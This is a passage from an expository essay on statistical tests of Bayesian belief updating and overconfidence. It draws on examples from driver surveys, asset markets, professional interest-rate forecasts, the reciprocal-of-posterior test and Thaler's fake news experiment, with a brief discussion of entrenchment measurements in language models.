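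Suppose a researcher surveys only drivers who have had no accident. These drivers give themselves a 5/9 chance of high skill, and 5/9 of them are highly skilled, so they are still calibrated. But suppose he uses a test track to find highly skilled drivers and surveys only those. They also give themselves 5/9, but all of them are highly skilled, so they look badly underconfident. If he surveys only medium drivers, their average answer is 1/3 and none of them is highly skilled, so they look overconfident. This happens because the drivers allowed for their accident records when they estimated their skill, but couldn't allow for test results they didn't know.

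Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, conclude that data on how many people rank themselves above average can't show overconfidence alone. A stronger statement can. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008), in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, set out the limit. If a share y of a population give themselves a probability of at least q of being in the top share x, their beliefs can all be rational only if

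q × y ≤ x

Suppose seven people in ten think they have at least an even chance of being in the top three. If those beliefs were calibrated, at least 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% of all ten people would be in the top three on average, which is impossible because only 30% can be. If six in ten think so, the product is exactly 30% and there is no contradiction. The prosecutor could convict at most 60% of defendants for the same reason.

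The limit depends on what people mean by their answers. In a survey by Ola Svenson, 46% of American drivers put themselves in the top 20% for skill. If they meant that they had at least an even chance of being there, their beliefs could be accurate only if at least 23% of drivers (half of 46%) were in the top 20%, so some of them were overconfident. If they were reporting where their average estimate of their own skill would put them, Benoît and colleagues say the answers could be rational.

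This test still assumes something about priors, namely that everyone starts out knowing how skill is distributed in the population. Dorst objects that researchers can't generally assume that priors match the frequencies on a test. For a quiz, a researcher can make the assumption more reasonable by showing people how others scored.

 

Benoît, Dubra and Moore later ran two experiments on easy quizzes, using tests based on this model (*Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*). People overrated their standing more than a rational population interested only in money could have. So the argument about drivers shows only that a simple count of high self-ratings can't establish overconfidence, not that people are free of it.

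### How miscalibrated priors tilt the regression

The regression test of He and colleagues assumes that the expected change in belief is zero at every value of the prior. Average calibration isn't enough for this. Take again the person who gives 80% to claims that are true 86% of the time and 20% to claims that are true 14% of the time. She now sees a signal of 90% accuracy about each claim and updates correctly. At either prior, the separation of this signal is 0.532, so the drift identity gives

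at 80%: (0.86 − 0.80) × 0.532 = +0.032

at 20%: (0.14 − 0.20) × 0.532 = −0.032

Her high beliefs rise by 3.2 points on average and her low ones fall by 3.2. Her overall drift is zero, but a line through the two points has a slope of about 0.11. He et al. would call this entrenchment, but her initial beliefs were too cautious and good evidence corrected them.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect. The table shows the same signal applied to several sets of priors, with equal numbers of claims at 80% and 20%.

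| Priors | True at 80% | True at 20% | Average change at 80% | Average change at 20% | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 86% | 14% | +3.2 points | −3.2 points | +0.11 |
| Calibrated | 80% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 74% | 26% | −3.2 points | +3.2 points | −0.11 |
| Very overconfident | 68% | 32% | −6.4 points | +6.4 points | −0.21 |
| Five points too low throughout | 85% | 25% | +2.7 points | +2.7 points | 0 |

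The very overconfident group is about as overconfident as Dorst's participants were overall. Everyone in it followed Bayes' rule, but a researcher would conclude from the group's slope that they overreact to news. The movement test would lead to the same conclusion, because movement is 57% greater than uncertainty reduction. The last group fails the simple drift test but passes the regression, so neither test can replace the other.

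The slope also depends on the strength of the evidence. If the signal were only 60% accurate, the underconfident person's slope would be about 0.005 instead of 0.11. A model that learns more from its reasoning can therefore get a worse score than one that learns almost nothing, even if their priors are equally underconfident.

Cautious priors could plausibly produce slopes of the size that He and colleagues found. Their average slope for contested Reddit opinions was 0.103, close to the underconfident person's slope. Their average for step-by-step forecasting was 0.037, which the same 90% signal would produce if claims given a prior of 80% were true about 82% of the time and claims given 20% were true about 18% of the time. The models received no outside evidence as they reasoned, but a model might start with a cautious estimate and then make better use of the information it already had.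 He and colleagues report a small tendency for beliefs to move towards the truth, which fits this account.

Other evidence suggests that the entrenchment is real. When He and colleagues told models to argue only for their existing belief, the forecasting slope rose in five of the six models they compared, including from 0.002 to 0.090 for GPT-4o. That instruction would obviously make the reasoning more one-sided, but it is hard to see why it would make first impressions more cautious.

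The link between steep slopes and poor forecasts isn't conclusive, because underconfident priors also make forecasts worse. After the 90% signal, the underconfident person has a Brier score of 0.067. Someone who started at the correct 86% and 14% on the same claims would have a slope of zero and a score of 0.065. The difference is small, but it is in the direction that He and colleagues observed. They knew the outcomes of their forecasting questions, so they could have checked the priors directly, but they did not publish a calibration curve for the priors.

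### What a study should report

The most useful thing to publish alongside a drift test is a table that gives, for each level of the prior, the number of claims, the share that were true and the average change in belief. Readers can then see whether beliefs moved towards the true rate at each level, and whether the priors were accurate enough for zero to be the right benchmark. Judging individuals requires such a table for each person, or at least for each group of people with similar habits.

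He should also say how he chose the claims and whether he knew the answers when he chose them. A random draw from a list fixed beforehand is much easier to defend than a set of interesting examples. If claims share a subject or a period, he should group them when he calculates standard errors. He should report how strong the evidence was at each level, where he can measure it, because average calibration protects the simple drift test only when the evidence is equally strong at every level.

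Such a table needs many claims. A six-point error in the priors was enough to produce a slope of 0.11. To have an 80% chance of detecting that error at a prior of 80%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a researcher needs about 320 independent claims at that prior alone. A researcher with a hundred claims spread over the whole scale could easily miss miscalibration large enough to account for the result.

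Calibration can't be checked on some questions. Nobody can count how many of the contested opinions on Reddit are true, so nobody can show that the ones a model gave an 80% probability were true 80% of the time. A researcher who applies the regression to such opinions can report that strong views grew stronger, but has no calibration data to argue that they shouldn't have.

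## Evidence from markets and professional forecasters

A forecast of next quarter's interest rate can soon be checked against the actual rate, unlike most contested opinions on Reddit. Economists have compared forecasts and market prices with later outcomes for about half a century. They have found patterns in the errors, but still disagree about whether these come from bad reasoning or from good reasoning that began with inaccurate beliefs.

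### The rational-expectations assumption

Most tests in this field assume rational expectations, meaning that people's subjective distribution is the true distribution. A forecaster with rational expectations doesn't know next year's interest rate, but she knows how likely each possible rate is, given what she has seen. Her errors average zero, and nothing she knew when she made a forecast helps predict its error.

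Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, stress that a forecaster can fail such tests either because she reasons badly or because she doesn't know the true model of the economy, including the exact values of its parameters. Nobody knows that model, so forecasters have to learn about it as data arrive, and researchers later judge them on the same data.

### Investors who have to estimate an average

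Lewellen and Shanken (2002), in *Learning, Asset-Pricing Tests, and Market Efficiency*, describe a stock market where everybody reasons perfectly but lacks one fact. A stock pays a dividend each year, which varies at random around a mean that never changes. Investors know how much dividends vary but not the mean. They start with no opinion about it, so their best estimate is the average dividend so far. If they are also indifferent to risk, then

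price = average dividend so far ÷ interest rate

Suppose the interest rate is 5% and the true mean dividend is 0.05, so the stock would cost exactly 1 if investors knew the mean. Dividends have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the first ten happen to average 0.08, which is only about one standard error too high, the price will be 1.60. Investors expect the next dividend to be 0.08 and the price to stay where it is. But the next dividend will really be 0.05 on average, so it will tend to disappoint them and lower their estimate. The true expected change in price is

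(true mean − average so far) ÷ (interest rate × (years so far + 1)) = −0.03 ÷ 0.55 = −0.055

Investors expect to earn 5% over the next year, but their true expected return is slightly below zero. The price is a martingale under their subjective distribution but drifts towards 1 under the true distribution.

A researcher who studies the whole record will find that poor returns tended to follow high prices, and may well conclude that investors overreacted to good dividends. In Lewellen and Shanken's simulations of 70 years of data, the correlation between returns and the earlier average dividend was −0.26 when investors had to learn the mean dividend. Even when investors knew the mean, the correlation was −0.14, because short samples produce some negative correlation by themselves.

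Prices in this market also look too volatile. In 1981 Robert Shiller argued that a rational forecast can't vary more than the thing it forecasts, so a stock's price should vary less than the value of the dividends that investors go on to receive. (Augenblick and Rabin's comparison of movement with uncertainty reduction is a related test.) With the figures above, the price after ten years has a standard deviation of about 0.63 across possible histories, twice the 0.31 for the value of later dividends. Prices fail Shiller's test for the first 40 years. His argument does hold under the investors' own probabilities, because they think the mean could be almost anything and so are much more uncertain about later dividends.

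Investors in this market know that returns tend to reverse, but they can't profit from it because they don't know whether today's price is too high or too low. The researcher's hindsight is only part of the explanation, because Lewellen and Shanken prove that even a rule anyone could follow in real time earns an excess profit on average. The rule holds the stock only when the average dividend so far is below 0.06, and otherwise holds a safe asset. The average profit is taken over many possible histories that share the same true mean. In histories where past dividends average less than 0.06, they also tend to average less than the true mean, so the stock tends to be cheap. An investor has only one history and doesn't know the true mean, and given what she has seen, she expects to gain nothing from the rule.

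The direction of the pattern depends on what investors believed at the start. In a second version of the model, the mean changes at fixed intervals, and each new mean comes from the same distribution. If investors overestimate how much the mean varies, they respond too strongly to recent dividends, and returns reverse. If they underestimate it, they respond too slowly, so good returns tend to follow good returns. If their prior has the right variance, returns are unpredictable on average.

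A real data set may include only a few changes in the average growth rate of dividends. Lewellen and Shanken simulated about 75 years of dividends in which this average took between two and six values. They regressed returns on the dividend yield (dividends divided by price), a common way to look for predictable returns. When investors had the right prior, the slope was at most about one standard error above zero on average. For American stocks from 1941 to 1997, the slope was 2.27 standard errors above zero. Learning might therefore explain part of the real pattern, though they warn that their simulations leave out many features of the market.

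In *Stock Market Volatility and Learning*, Adam, Marcet and Nicolini (2016) model investors who learn how prices behave from past prices. This learning produces both momentum and reversals, and the model matches the volatility of stock returns and their predictability over long periods. The model departs slightly from rational expectations, though the investors learn optimally given their beliefs.

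### When investors have hundreds of clues

*Market efficiency in the age of big data* (Martin and Nagel, 2022) models investors who have a harder task than estimating one average. Estimating an average gets easier every year, so a sceptic could argue that investors should have finished learning it long ago. In the model, each company has many characteristics, and its dividend growth is a weighted sum of these plus chance. Investors can see the characteristics but have to learn the weights. Their prior is correct, meaning that the true weights are drawn from the distribution they believe in. They don't care about risk, and the interest rate is zero, so each return is an error in their forecast.

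These investors can't avoid two kinds of error. They know that very large weights are unlikely, so they shrink their estimates towards zero and underreact to characteristics that matter. Some of the noise in past dividends also correlates with a characteristic by chance, and they mistake part of it for a real effect. For a Bayesian with the right prior, these errors cancel on average over many possible economies, but in any one economy they leave some characteristics overvalued and others undervalued.

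A test on past data looks for a relation between companies' characteristics and their returns over the same period. Suppose there are 1,000 companies with 500 characteristics, which account for half the variation in growth over a decade, and investors have already learned for four periods of about a decade each. By Martin and Nagel's formula, the test statistic, which adds up the squared effects, will be about 21% larger on average than if investors had known the weights on the characteristics, an increase of more than three standard errors. With only five characteristics, the increase would be 25% but only 0.4 standard errors, which is too small to notice. In Martin and Nagel's simulations, a test designed to reject 5% of the time when investors are perfectly informed rejected more than 90% of the time when investors were Bayesian and there were over 500 characteristics.

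The researcher can instead test on new data, by finding which characteristics went with high returns in one period and buying stocks with those characteristics in the next. His expected profit is then zero, because investors have already seen the same returns and adjusted their prices. More surprisingly, in this model his expected profit is also zero if he applies the estimates to an earlier period.

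This is compatible with the profitable trading rule in Lewellen and Shanken's model because the two results take different averages. Lewellen and Shanken hold the true mean fixed, while Martin and Nagel average over true weights drawn from the investors' own prior. The economy has only one set of true weights, so a test on new data can show a profit or loss even if every investor is Bayesian. Martin and Nagel warn that ordinary standard errors don't allow for this. They suggest basing the standard error on the average squared return, which also reflects the chance draw of weights, instead of the spread around the average return.

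They also tried both kinds of test on American stocks, predicting each stock's next monthly return from its monthly returns over the previous ten years and the squares of those returns. Across five decades of past data, they found strong patterns, including the well-known tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well. The patterns were much weaker when they estimated them in 20-year windows and applied them to later returns. Those later returns were still somewhat predictable in the early decades, but almost not at all in recent years.

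Learning from a correct prior doesn't explain the return predictability that remained in the early decades. Martin and Nagel suggest that investors then couldn't process price histories as well as investors can now. The later decline in predictability fits their model, but it would also fit a market in which biased investors lost money to traders who had read the research.

### Professional forecasts of interest rates

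A market price depends on how people feel about risk as well as on what they expect, so surveys of forecasters offer a more direct test. Farmer and colleagues used the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs, to study predictions of the interest rate on three-month US government debt from 1981 to 2019. Forecasts for four quarters ahead were 0.70 percentage points too high on average. Errors also tended to repeat, so if a forecast for the next quarter was too high, the one after it probably was too.

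Another test, which Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed in 2015, asks whether people change their forecasts by the right amount:

outcome − forecast = slope × latest change in the forecast + constant

Under rational expectations, the slope is zero. A positive slope means forecasters underreact, because after they raise a forecast, the outcome tends to be higher still. A negative slope means they overreact. For interest rates three quarters ahead, the slope was 0.62, so forecasts that had just risen by one point would have been more accurate on average if they had risen by about 1.6 points.

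To test whether learning could produce these results, Farmer and colleagues modeled a Bayesian forecaster who treats the interest rate as the sum of two parts, one moved by permanent shocks and the other by shocks that fade. She doesn't know how quickly the temporary shocks fade, or how much of each quarter's surprise is permanent. She starts in 1951, when the Federal Reserve stopped holding rates down to help finance government debt, and updates her beliefs as actual rates come in. Her initial best guess is that permanent shocks account for 9% of the variance of the surprises and that half of a temporary shock is gone after about eight months, but she is quite unsure of both figures.

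Rates then rose for three decades to unprecedented levels and fell for most of the next four. A forecaster who thinks most changes are temporary will keep expecting rates to return to normal. The table compares her forecasts with the real ones.

| Statistic | With rational expectations | Survey | Bayesian forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, four quarters ahead | 0 | −0.70 | −0.51 |
| Correlation between successive errors, one quarter ahead | 0 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
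| Slope on the latest change, one quarter ahead | 0 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Slope on the latest change, three quarters ahead | 0 | 0.62 | 0.89 |

The match is good for such a simple model, although the Bayesian forecaster underreacts more than the real ones did.

The forecaster learns slowly because very different long-run patterns can look almost the same from one quarter to the next. When rates turn out to be more persistent than she thought, she also can't easily tell whether more of the shocks are permanent or the temporary ones fade more slowly. Farmer and colleagues simulated 500 histories using true parameters they had chosen. In these simulations, forecasters who began by underestimating persistence still underestimated it by a wide margin almost 70 years later.

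The slope in these simulations also depends strongly on the prior. For forecasts three quarters ahead, it averaged 0.41 when the initial beliefs put persistence too low, 0.01 when they were centred on the truth, and −0.53 when they put persistence too high. A researcher using Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test would conclude that the forecasters underreacted in the first case, reacted correctly in the second and overreacted in the third, though all of them followed Bayes' rule.

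Farmer and colleagues chose the 1951 beliefs by searching for those that best reproduced the errors, which is a weakness. They argue that the beliefs they found are still reasonable. Outside wartime, the United States had been on a gold or silver standard for most of its history. The yield on British government perpetual bonds, for which records begin in 1727, had never risen above 6%. Someone who knew this history would have had little reason to expect what followed.

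They also tried a forecaster with much vaguer initial beliefs. Its errors matched those in the survey less closely, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall, so it is hard to fault real forecasters for starting with firmer ones. Using only past interest rates, both artificial forecasters had errors about 3% smaller than those in the survey. But they saw the whole quarter's rates before making their predictions, while the professionals had to answer around the middle of each quarter, so the difference does not necessarily show that the professionals reasoned a little worse than a Bayesian would.

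A similar model did less well on economic growth, which Farmer and colleagues studied using Congressional Budget Office forecasts from 1976 to 2019. Growth four years ahead tended to be lower when the office had predicted higher growth, and the model reproduced this pattern. But the model's two-year-ahead forecasts were too high by 1.65 points on average, compared with 0.27 for the office's.

### A sluggish group of excitable people

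Coibion and Gorodnichenko instead attribute underreaction to imperfect information, either because people check the news only occasionally or because what they see is noisy. This explanation is plausible for households, but Farmer and colleagues doubt that it applies to professionals, who follow the news every day and can look up the exact interest rate.

In 2020, Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer found that average forecasts usually underreact to news, while individual forecasters overreact for many of the same economic variables. They explained both patterns with a model that combines noisy information with a bias called diagnostic expectations, in which people give too much weight to outcomes that the latest news has made more likely.

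A group's average forecast can underreact even when its members overreact. Suppose inflation will be two points above normal, and each forecaster sees a private signal that is right on average but so noisy that a Bayesian would move only halfway towards it. The signals average two points, so the average forecast rises by one point and is one point too low. The slope of the group's forecast errors on its forecast revisions is therefore 1, although every member is Bayesian. An individual whose signal is two points also raises her forecast by one, but inflation averages one point above normal across all the occasions when she sees such a signal, so her own slope is zero.

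Now suppose that everyone overreacts and moves 70% of the way. The average forecast rises by 1.4 points and is still 0.6 too low, which gives a slope of 0.43, so a researcher who looks only at the average forecast will wrongly conclude that people underreact. But an individual who sees a signal of two points forecasts 1.4 when she should forecast 1, which gives her a slope of −0.29.

Individual forecasts of interest rates don't fit this explanation. Like Bordalo and coauthors, Farmer and colleagues find that individual forecasters underreact to news about interest rates, though less than the group does. If noise were the only problem, Bayesians' forecast revisions wouldn't predict their errors, and diagnostic expectations would make forecasters overreact. The underreaction must therefore have another cause. A shared belief that rate changes are temporary would produce it.

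Learning from a shared prior does not fully explain the variables for which individual forecasters overreact. A prior that overstated persistence could make individuals overreact, but it would make the group overreact too. Farmer and colleagues accept that diagnostic expectations could be added to their model to explain these cases. They disagree with Bordalo and coauthors mainly about why the group's forecasts adjust slowly, and forecasters could be biased while still learning their model.

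### Telling slow learning from bias

If people are learning about a world that doesn't change, their errors should become less predictable over time, whereas a tendency to overreact may persist. In Lewellen and Shanken's model, if the average dividend observed so far is 0.03 above the true mean, the next price falls by 0.055 on average after ten years of data, but by only about 0.006 after a hundred. The observed average is also much less likely to be that far from the true mean after a hundred years.

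A pattern that fades is therefore some evidence of learning, but one that persists is only weak evidence against it, because learning about the long run can take longer than any available record covers. No survey will last long enough to test Farmer and colleagues' further point that learning might continue for centuries if the true parameters change now and then.

Comparing different variables is more practical. Learning should be quick when a pattern repeats often, as the seasons do, and slow when a variable wanders for decades. One theory holds that long-term interest rates reflect the short-term rates people expect. Farmer and colleagues cite Gregory Mankiw and Jeffrey Miron's finding that this theory failed less badly before the Federal Reserve existed, when interest rates had a strong seasonal pattern that traders could presumably learn. A general tendency to overreact or underreact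 wouldn't obviously predict this difference.

Researchers can also test for underreaction on new data. If forecasters reliably underreact, anyone should be able to improve on their forecasts by moving a bit further in the direction of their latest change. Francesco Bianchi, Sydney Ludvigson and Sai Ma added past changes in forecasts to a forecasting model, and its predictions on new data got worse, even though forecasters fail the usual tests of rational expectations when those tests use the same changes. This suggests that forecasters couldn't have used the pattern at the time. Even a pattern that holds up on new data doesn't prove bias, because people whose prior was wrong may still be correcting it.

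The best way to judge whether the prior was reasonable when people held it is to use evidence from before the forecasts began, and few studies have as much as the two centuries of bond yields that support the 1951 beliefs. The case is weaker for 1990, when Farmer and colleagues let their forecaster reset some of her beliefs. They argue that by then the Federal Reserve had convinced people that it would keep inflation low, so permanent shocks to interest rates would be smaller. That is plausible, and the reset helps the model match the gap between long-term and short-term rates. But they again chose the new beliefs to fit the errors they wanted to explain. If researchers can add a change of belief wherever the model fits badly, they have nearly as much freedom as Molavi's theorem allows. They could avoid this by estimating the prior only from data that forecasters already had, or by using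 a test such as Peter Bossaerts's, which allows for a biased prior.

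## Tests that work when priors are wrong

Farmer and colleagues had to estimate what forecasters might have believed in 1951, and their conclusion about those forecasters depends on that estimate. A test whose result didn't depend on people's initial beliefs would avoid this problem. Researchers can build one by using the true answer once they know it, by sending people a message from which a Bayesian should learn nothing, or by asking people beforehand how they expect their beliefs to change. None of these methods requires calibrated priors, but each requires some other assumption.

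### An average that ignores the prior

How much more confident a Bayesian becomes in a true claim, on average, depends on her prior and on the strength of her evidence, which a researcher often can't measure. But one average stays put however strong the evidence is. It uses the reciprocal of her probability for the truth, meaning 1 divided by that probability:

average of (1 ÷ posterior) = 1 ÷ prior

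The average weights each signal by how often it really occurs when the claim is true. The result holds only if the likelihoods are correct and every signal she expects is possible when the claim is true.

The believer with a prior of 0.3 starts with a reciprocal of 3.33. A favourable signal of 70% accuracy raises her belief to 0.5, with a reciprocal of 2, and an unfavourable one lowers it to 0.155, with a reciprocal of 6.44. If the claim is true, the average reciprocal after the signal is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6.44 = 3.33, the same as before it.

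To prove it, turn Bayes' rule upside down:

1 ÷ posterior = overall chance of the signal ÷ (prior × chance of the signal if the claim is true)

To average this, we multiply it by the real frequency of each signal and add up the results. If the believer's likelihoods are correct, the real frequency is the chance of the signal if the claim is true, so it cancels the same figure in the denominator. This leaves each signal's overall chance divided by the prior. The believer's overall chances depend on her prior, but they always add up to 1, so the sum is 1 ÷ prior.

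The result is easier to see in odds. Her odds against the truth start at 7 to 3, or 2.33. They fall to 1 after a favourable signal and rise to 5.44 after an unfavourable one. Their average stays at 2.33, but the average probability she gives the truth rises from 0.3 to 0.397, because a large rise in the odds against a claim that already looks unlikely lowers its probability only slightly.

Multiplying both sides by the prior gives a more useful form:

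average of (prior ÷ posterior) = 1

A researcher can now pool people who had different priors and saw evidence of different strengths, without knowing how strong the evidence was. If a claim is false, the researcher uses the probability people assigned to its being false.

The method works even on a single claim, where the drift test fails. In the earlier example, a thousand experts each give a claim a probability of 0.7 and receive separate signals of 70% accuracy. If the claim is true, their average belief rises by 4.1 points, which looks like a violation. But the ratio of prior to posterior is 0.7 ÷ 0.845 = 0.829 for the 70% who see a favourable signal and 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 for the rest, so the average ratio across all the experts is 1.

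If some evidence would conclusively rule out a claim, the average ratio of prior to posterior when the claim is true can be below 1, even for a Bayesian with correct likelihoods. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.3 to a bridge being sound. She thinks an inspection would reveal a crack in 40% of unsound bridges and in no sound ones, so she expects a clean report with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. If the bridge is sound, the report is always clean, her belief rises to 0.417, and the ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.417 = 0.72. The ratio falls short of 1 by 0.28, the probability she gave to a crack being found, which can't happen if the bridge is sound. In general, the average equals the total probability she gave to the signals that are possible if the claim is true, so it is never above 1.

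### Which mistakes move the average

The table shows the average ratio for several people who start at 0.3 and see one signal of 70% accuracy.

| Believer | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule with correct likelihoods | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counts the signal twice | 1.53 | 1.23 |
| Thinks the signal is 90% accurate | 2.24 | 1.53 |
| Gives her prior half its proper weight | 0.76 | 1.16 |
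| Gives the signal half its proper weight | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Ignores the signal | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The method easily detects overreaction but hardly detects underreaction. People who neglect a low prior become too confident in the claim. This makes them look better than they are when the claim is true, so a researcher has to look at false claims as well. Someone who underreacts so much that they ignore the evidence altogether gets a perfect score.

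The person who thinks the signal is 90% accurate applies Bayes' rule correctly but still fails the test badly. A high average can therefore come from bad updating or incorrect likelihoods, and the researcher can't tell which from the average alone. He no longer assumes that priors are correct, but he still assumes that likelihoods are. If he dropped both assumptions, Molavi's theorem would apply, and almost any posteriors would be Bayesian.

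Still, knowing the answers lets him separate two groups that looked identical earlier. Both had a thousand people with a prior of 0.3, and both drifted upwards by 0.041. In the first group, 600 claims were true and the source was honest. In the second, 300 were true and the source slanted its reports on the false ones. The first group averages 1 on both true and false claims. The second averages 1 on the true claims but 1.10 on the 700 false ones, about nine standard errors above 1.

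In practice the main difficulty is small posteriors. If someone's real posterior for the truth is 10%, and she is equally likely to report 5% or 15%, the reciprocal of her report averages 13.3 instead of 10. Random error in posteriors therefore looks like overreaction. One person who rounds a posterior of 0.4% for the truth down to zero makes the average infinite. Errors in reported priors do less harm, because they cancel if they average zero and are unrelated to the posterior.

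### How far honest evidence can mislead

The same result explains the earlier limit on how far a Bayesian's belief in a true claim is likely to fall. The ratio of prior to posterior is never negative, so if it were 10 or more over a tenth of the time, its average would exceed 1, which the result rules out. When the evidence is honest and the Bayesian uses correct likelihoods, the probability that belief in the claim falls to a tenth of its prior or less is therefore at most 10%.

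The limit covers a whole inquiry, however long it lasts. Suppose she stops listening the first time her belief falls to a tenth of her prior or below. Everything she has heard by then counts as one large signal, so if the claim is true, the chance that she ever gets that low is at most 10%. With a prior of 0.3 and signals of 70% accuracy, she gets that low only if she has at some point seen four more unfavourable signals than favourable ones. For a true claim, the chance of this is (3/7)⁴, or about 3%.

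If the evidence on each claim is independent, a researcher can combine several claims by multiplying their ratios, because the product also averages at most 1. Suppose a person's belief fell to a quarter of its prior on each of three unrelated true claims. Each ratio is 4, so the product is 64, and honest evidence would produce a product that large at most once in 64 times. This assumes the researcher picked the claims before seeing how her beliefs had moved.

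The limit may seem to apply to a whole population. If it does, and a thousand people each see separate evidence about a true claim, at most about a hundred should end up at a tenth of their prior. A count of 150 would be more than five standard deviations too high.

But people read the same newspapers and repeat what their friends say. If all thousand rely on one report, then either all of them fall that far or nobody does, and there may be a 10% chance that they all do. The expected share of people misled is still at most 10%, but this guarantees only that the chance of at least half the crowd being misled this badly is no more than 20%. One population's loss of belief in one truth is therefore rather weak evidence of anything worse than bad luck, and weaker still if the researcher chose the topic because the population was wrong about it.

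### Bets that paid off

Bossaerts (1998), in *The Dynamics Of Equity Prices In Fallible Markets*, used the reciprocal to test whether traders learn correctly. He observed that economists who call a market efficient usually mean that it began with correct beliefs and updates them correctly, but in his view rationality requires only correct updating. The general theorem appeared in Bossaerts (2004), *Filtering returns for unspecified biases in priors when testing asset pricing theory*.

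The simplest case is a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If traders don't mind risk and the interest rate is zero, its price is the market's probability for the event. Among contracts that eventually pay, the old price divided by the new price should average 1, whatever the market's initial probability was. Bossaerts states this in terms of a "modified return", the change in price divided by the new price instead of the old one, which should average zero for these contracts.

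This test requires the researcher to discard the losing claims, although selecting claims by their outcomes would invalidate a test for drift. Researchers can therefore still test whether investors learned correctly using a database that omits failed companies, an omission that is usually a serious defect.

Bossaerts tried the method on an internet market at the University of Iowa, where people traded two contracts each month, one that paid out if Microsoft's share price finished the month above a set level and one that paid out if it finished below. Over sixteen months, the winning contracts had an average daily return of 9.7% (standard error 3.7 points). Their average modified return was −3.2% (standard error 2.2 points), which is not significantly different from zero.

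This is what good learning would produce, but sixteen months is not much data. By the usual calculation, the figures are compatible with a true average anywhere from about −8% to +1.5%. A market that overreacts has a negative modified return, so the data don't rule out quite a lot of overreaction.

Bossaerts also studied options on the S&P 500 share index, which pay a varying amount if the index ends above a set level and nothing if it doesn't. For these options, the theorem weights each modified return by the option's final payoff. He had 58 four-week price histories from 1991 to 1995, and the option paid in 40 of them. Each history stopped a week before the option expired, which excluded the conclusive news of the final day. Across the 40 histories in which the option paid, the weighted average of ordinary returns was 0.353, nearly three standard errors above zero. The weighted average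 of modified returns was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.114.

When Bossaerts put the losers back, prices were predictable. For each extra dollar in an option's price, the next day's price change was about ten cents higher, with a standard error of one cent. He concluded that traders had started from wrong priors and then learned correctly. However, he found some predictable modified returns among the cheapest options. The weighted average is also much noisier than the measure that showed prices were predictable, which weakens the contrast between the two results. He mentions low statistical power as a possible explanation.

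Bossaerts and Hillion (2001), in *IPO Post-Issue Markets*, studied a larger sample of 4,848 American companies that first sold shares to the public between 1975 and 1995. They found that investors' initial probabilities of default were biased, but they could not reject the hypothesis that investors learned rationally afterwards. Pricing was generally orderly, except for shares first sold for less than $6. Prices also moved gradually closer to those of a fully efficient market, as they should if evidence was correcting a bad prior.

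All of this assumes that investors knew how likely each piece of news was for a company that would survive and for one that would fail. That is a strong assumption in a new industry, where an investor who has no idea how many companies fail may not know what their early sales figures look like either.

### Messages that should teach a Bayesian nothing

Laboratory researchers can build likelihoods from people's own beliefs instead of using likelihoods that people might get wrong. They need to do this because it is often rational to trust news that agrees with one's beliefs. Suppose a woman is 80% sure of a claim, and a source is equally likely to be always right or always wrong. If the source endorses the claim, she should become 80% confident that the source is always right. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* credits Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro with observing that Bayesians who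 are unsure about a news source will show a form of confirmation bias. Finding that Republicans trust Republican news is therefore not enough to show that they are making a mistake.

In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2020) removed the advantage that agreeable news normally has. He asked people factual questions with numerical answers, such as what the American murder rate was at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. Each participant gave her median, the number she thought the answer was equally likely to be above or below. She then read a message saying that the answer was above or below her median. The message came from either True News, which was always right, or Fake News, which was always wrong, and she estimated the probability that it came from True News.

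A Bayesian should give the same reply to either message. True News sends "greater than" when the answer is above her median, and Fake News sends it when the answer is below her median. She gives each case a probability of one half, so the message is equally likely from both sources and is no evidence about which one sent it.

The test works even if a person's median is absurd. Her posterior should equal her prior after every signal, so the average posterior is the same no matter whose probabilities are used as weights. People who give too much or too little weight to their prior or to the evidence also have no reason to treat the two messages differently. A gap between the posteriors after the two messages therefore points to a preference for one of the answers.

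Thaler recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, in June 2018, and 987 of them passed his attention checks. The main results use 7,902 ratings from the 897 who preferred one of the two main parties, on nine political topics including crime, climate change, racial discrimination and gun laws. These participants rated messages that suited their party as 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap was significant on eight of the nine topics and larger among stronger partisans. Ratings on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, were between the two. A preregistered replication a year later confirmed the main findings.

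Participants also trusted Fake News more than True News on the political topics, by six points. Their guesses tended to be wrong in the direction their party would like, so a true message was often an unwelcome correction. Part of the gap remained after Thaler controlled for whether the message suited the person's party, and there was no gap on neutral questions.

Half the participants could revise their guesses. They were more likely to follow a message if it suited their party, and if it moved them further from the average guess. So beliefs can move apart even when the messages carry no information.

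The design's weak point is its reliance on participants' stated medians. Suppose a participant thinks the answer has probability x of being above her stated median, and that both sources are equally likely. If she is Bayesian, she will give True News a probability of x after "greater than" and 1 − x after "less than". A gap of 9.1 points needs an x of only about 0.545. If people's stated medians were off by less than five percentile points, always in the direction away from their party, Bayesian updating could produce the whole effect.

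Thaler considers whether mistaken guesses of the median could explain the gap. Random mistakes would not create one. Guesses biased towards the average person's could, but they would produce the same pattern on neutral questions, where he didn't find it. The results were similar among people whose guess lay exactly halfway between the upper and lower bounds they gave, so skewed beliefs don't seem to be responsible. He concedes that the gap could arise if the second page made people think harder and thinking harder moved them towards their party's view. But people spent no longer on welcome messages than on unwelcome ones (14.6 and 14.8 seconds), which gives that explanation little support.

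Some participants may also have had their own beliefs about which messages Fake News sends. If someone thinks it sends messages that suit her party 40% of the time, while True News does so half the time, Bayes' rule implies that she should trust welcome messages ten points more than unwelcome ones. She would also find a welcome message more informative than an unwelcome one she trusted equally, and so revise her guess more after it. Thaler found no sign of this, although he says the data are too imprecise to rule out that some participants held such beliefs.

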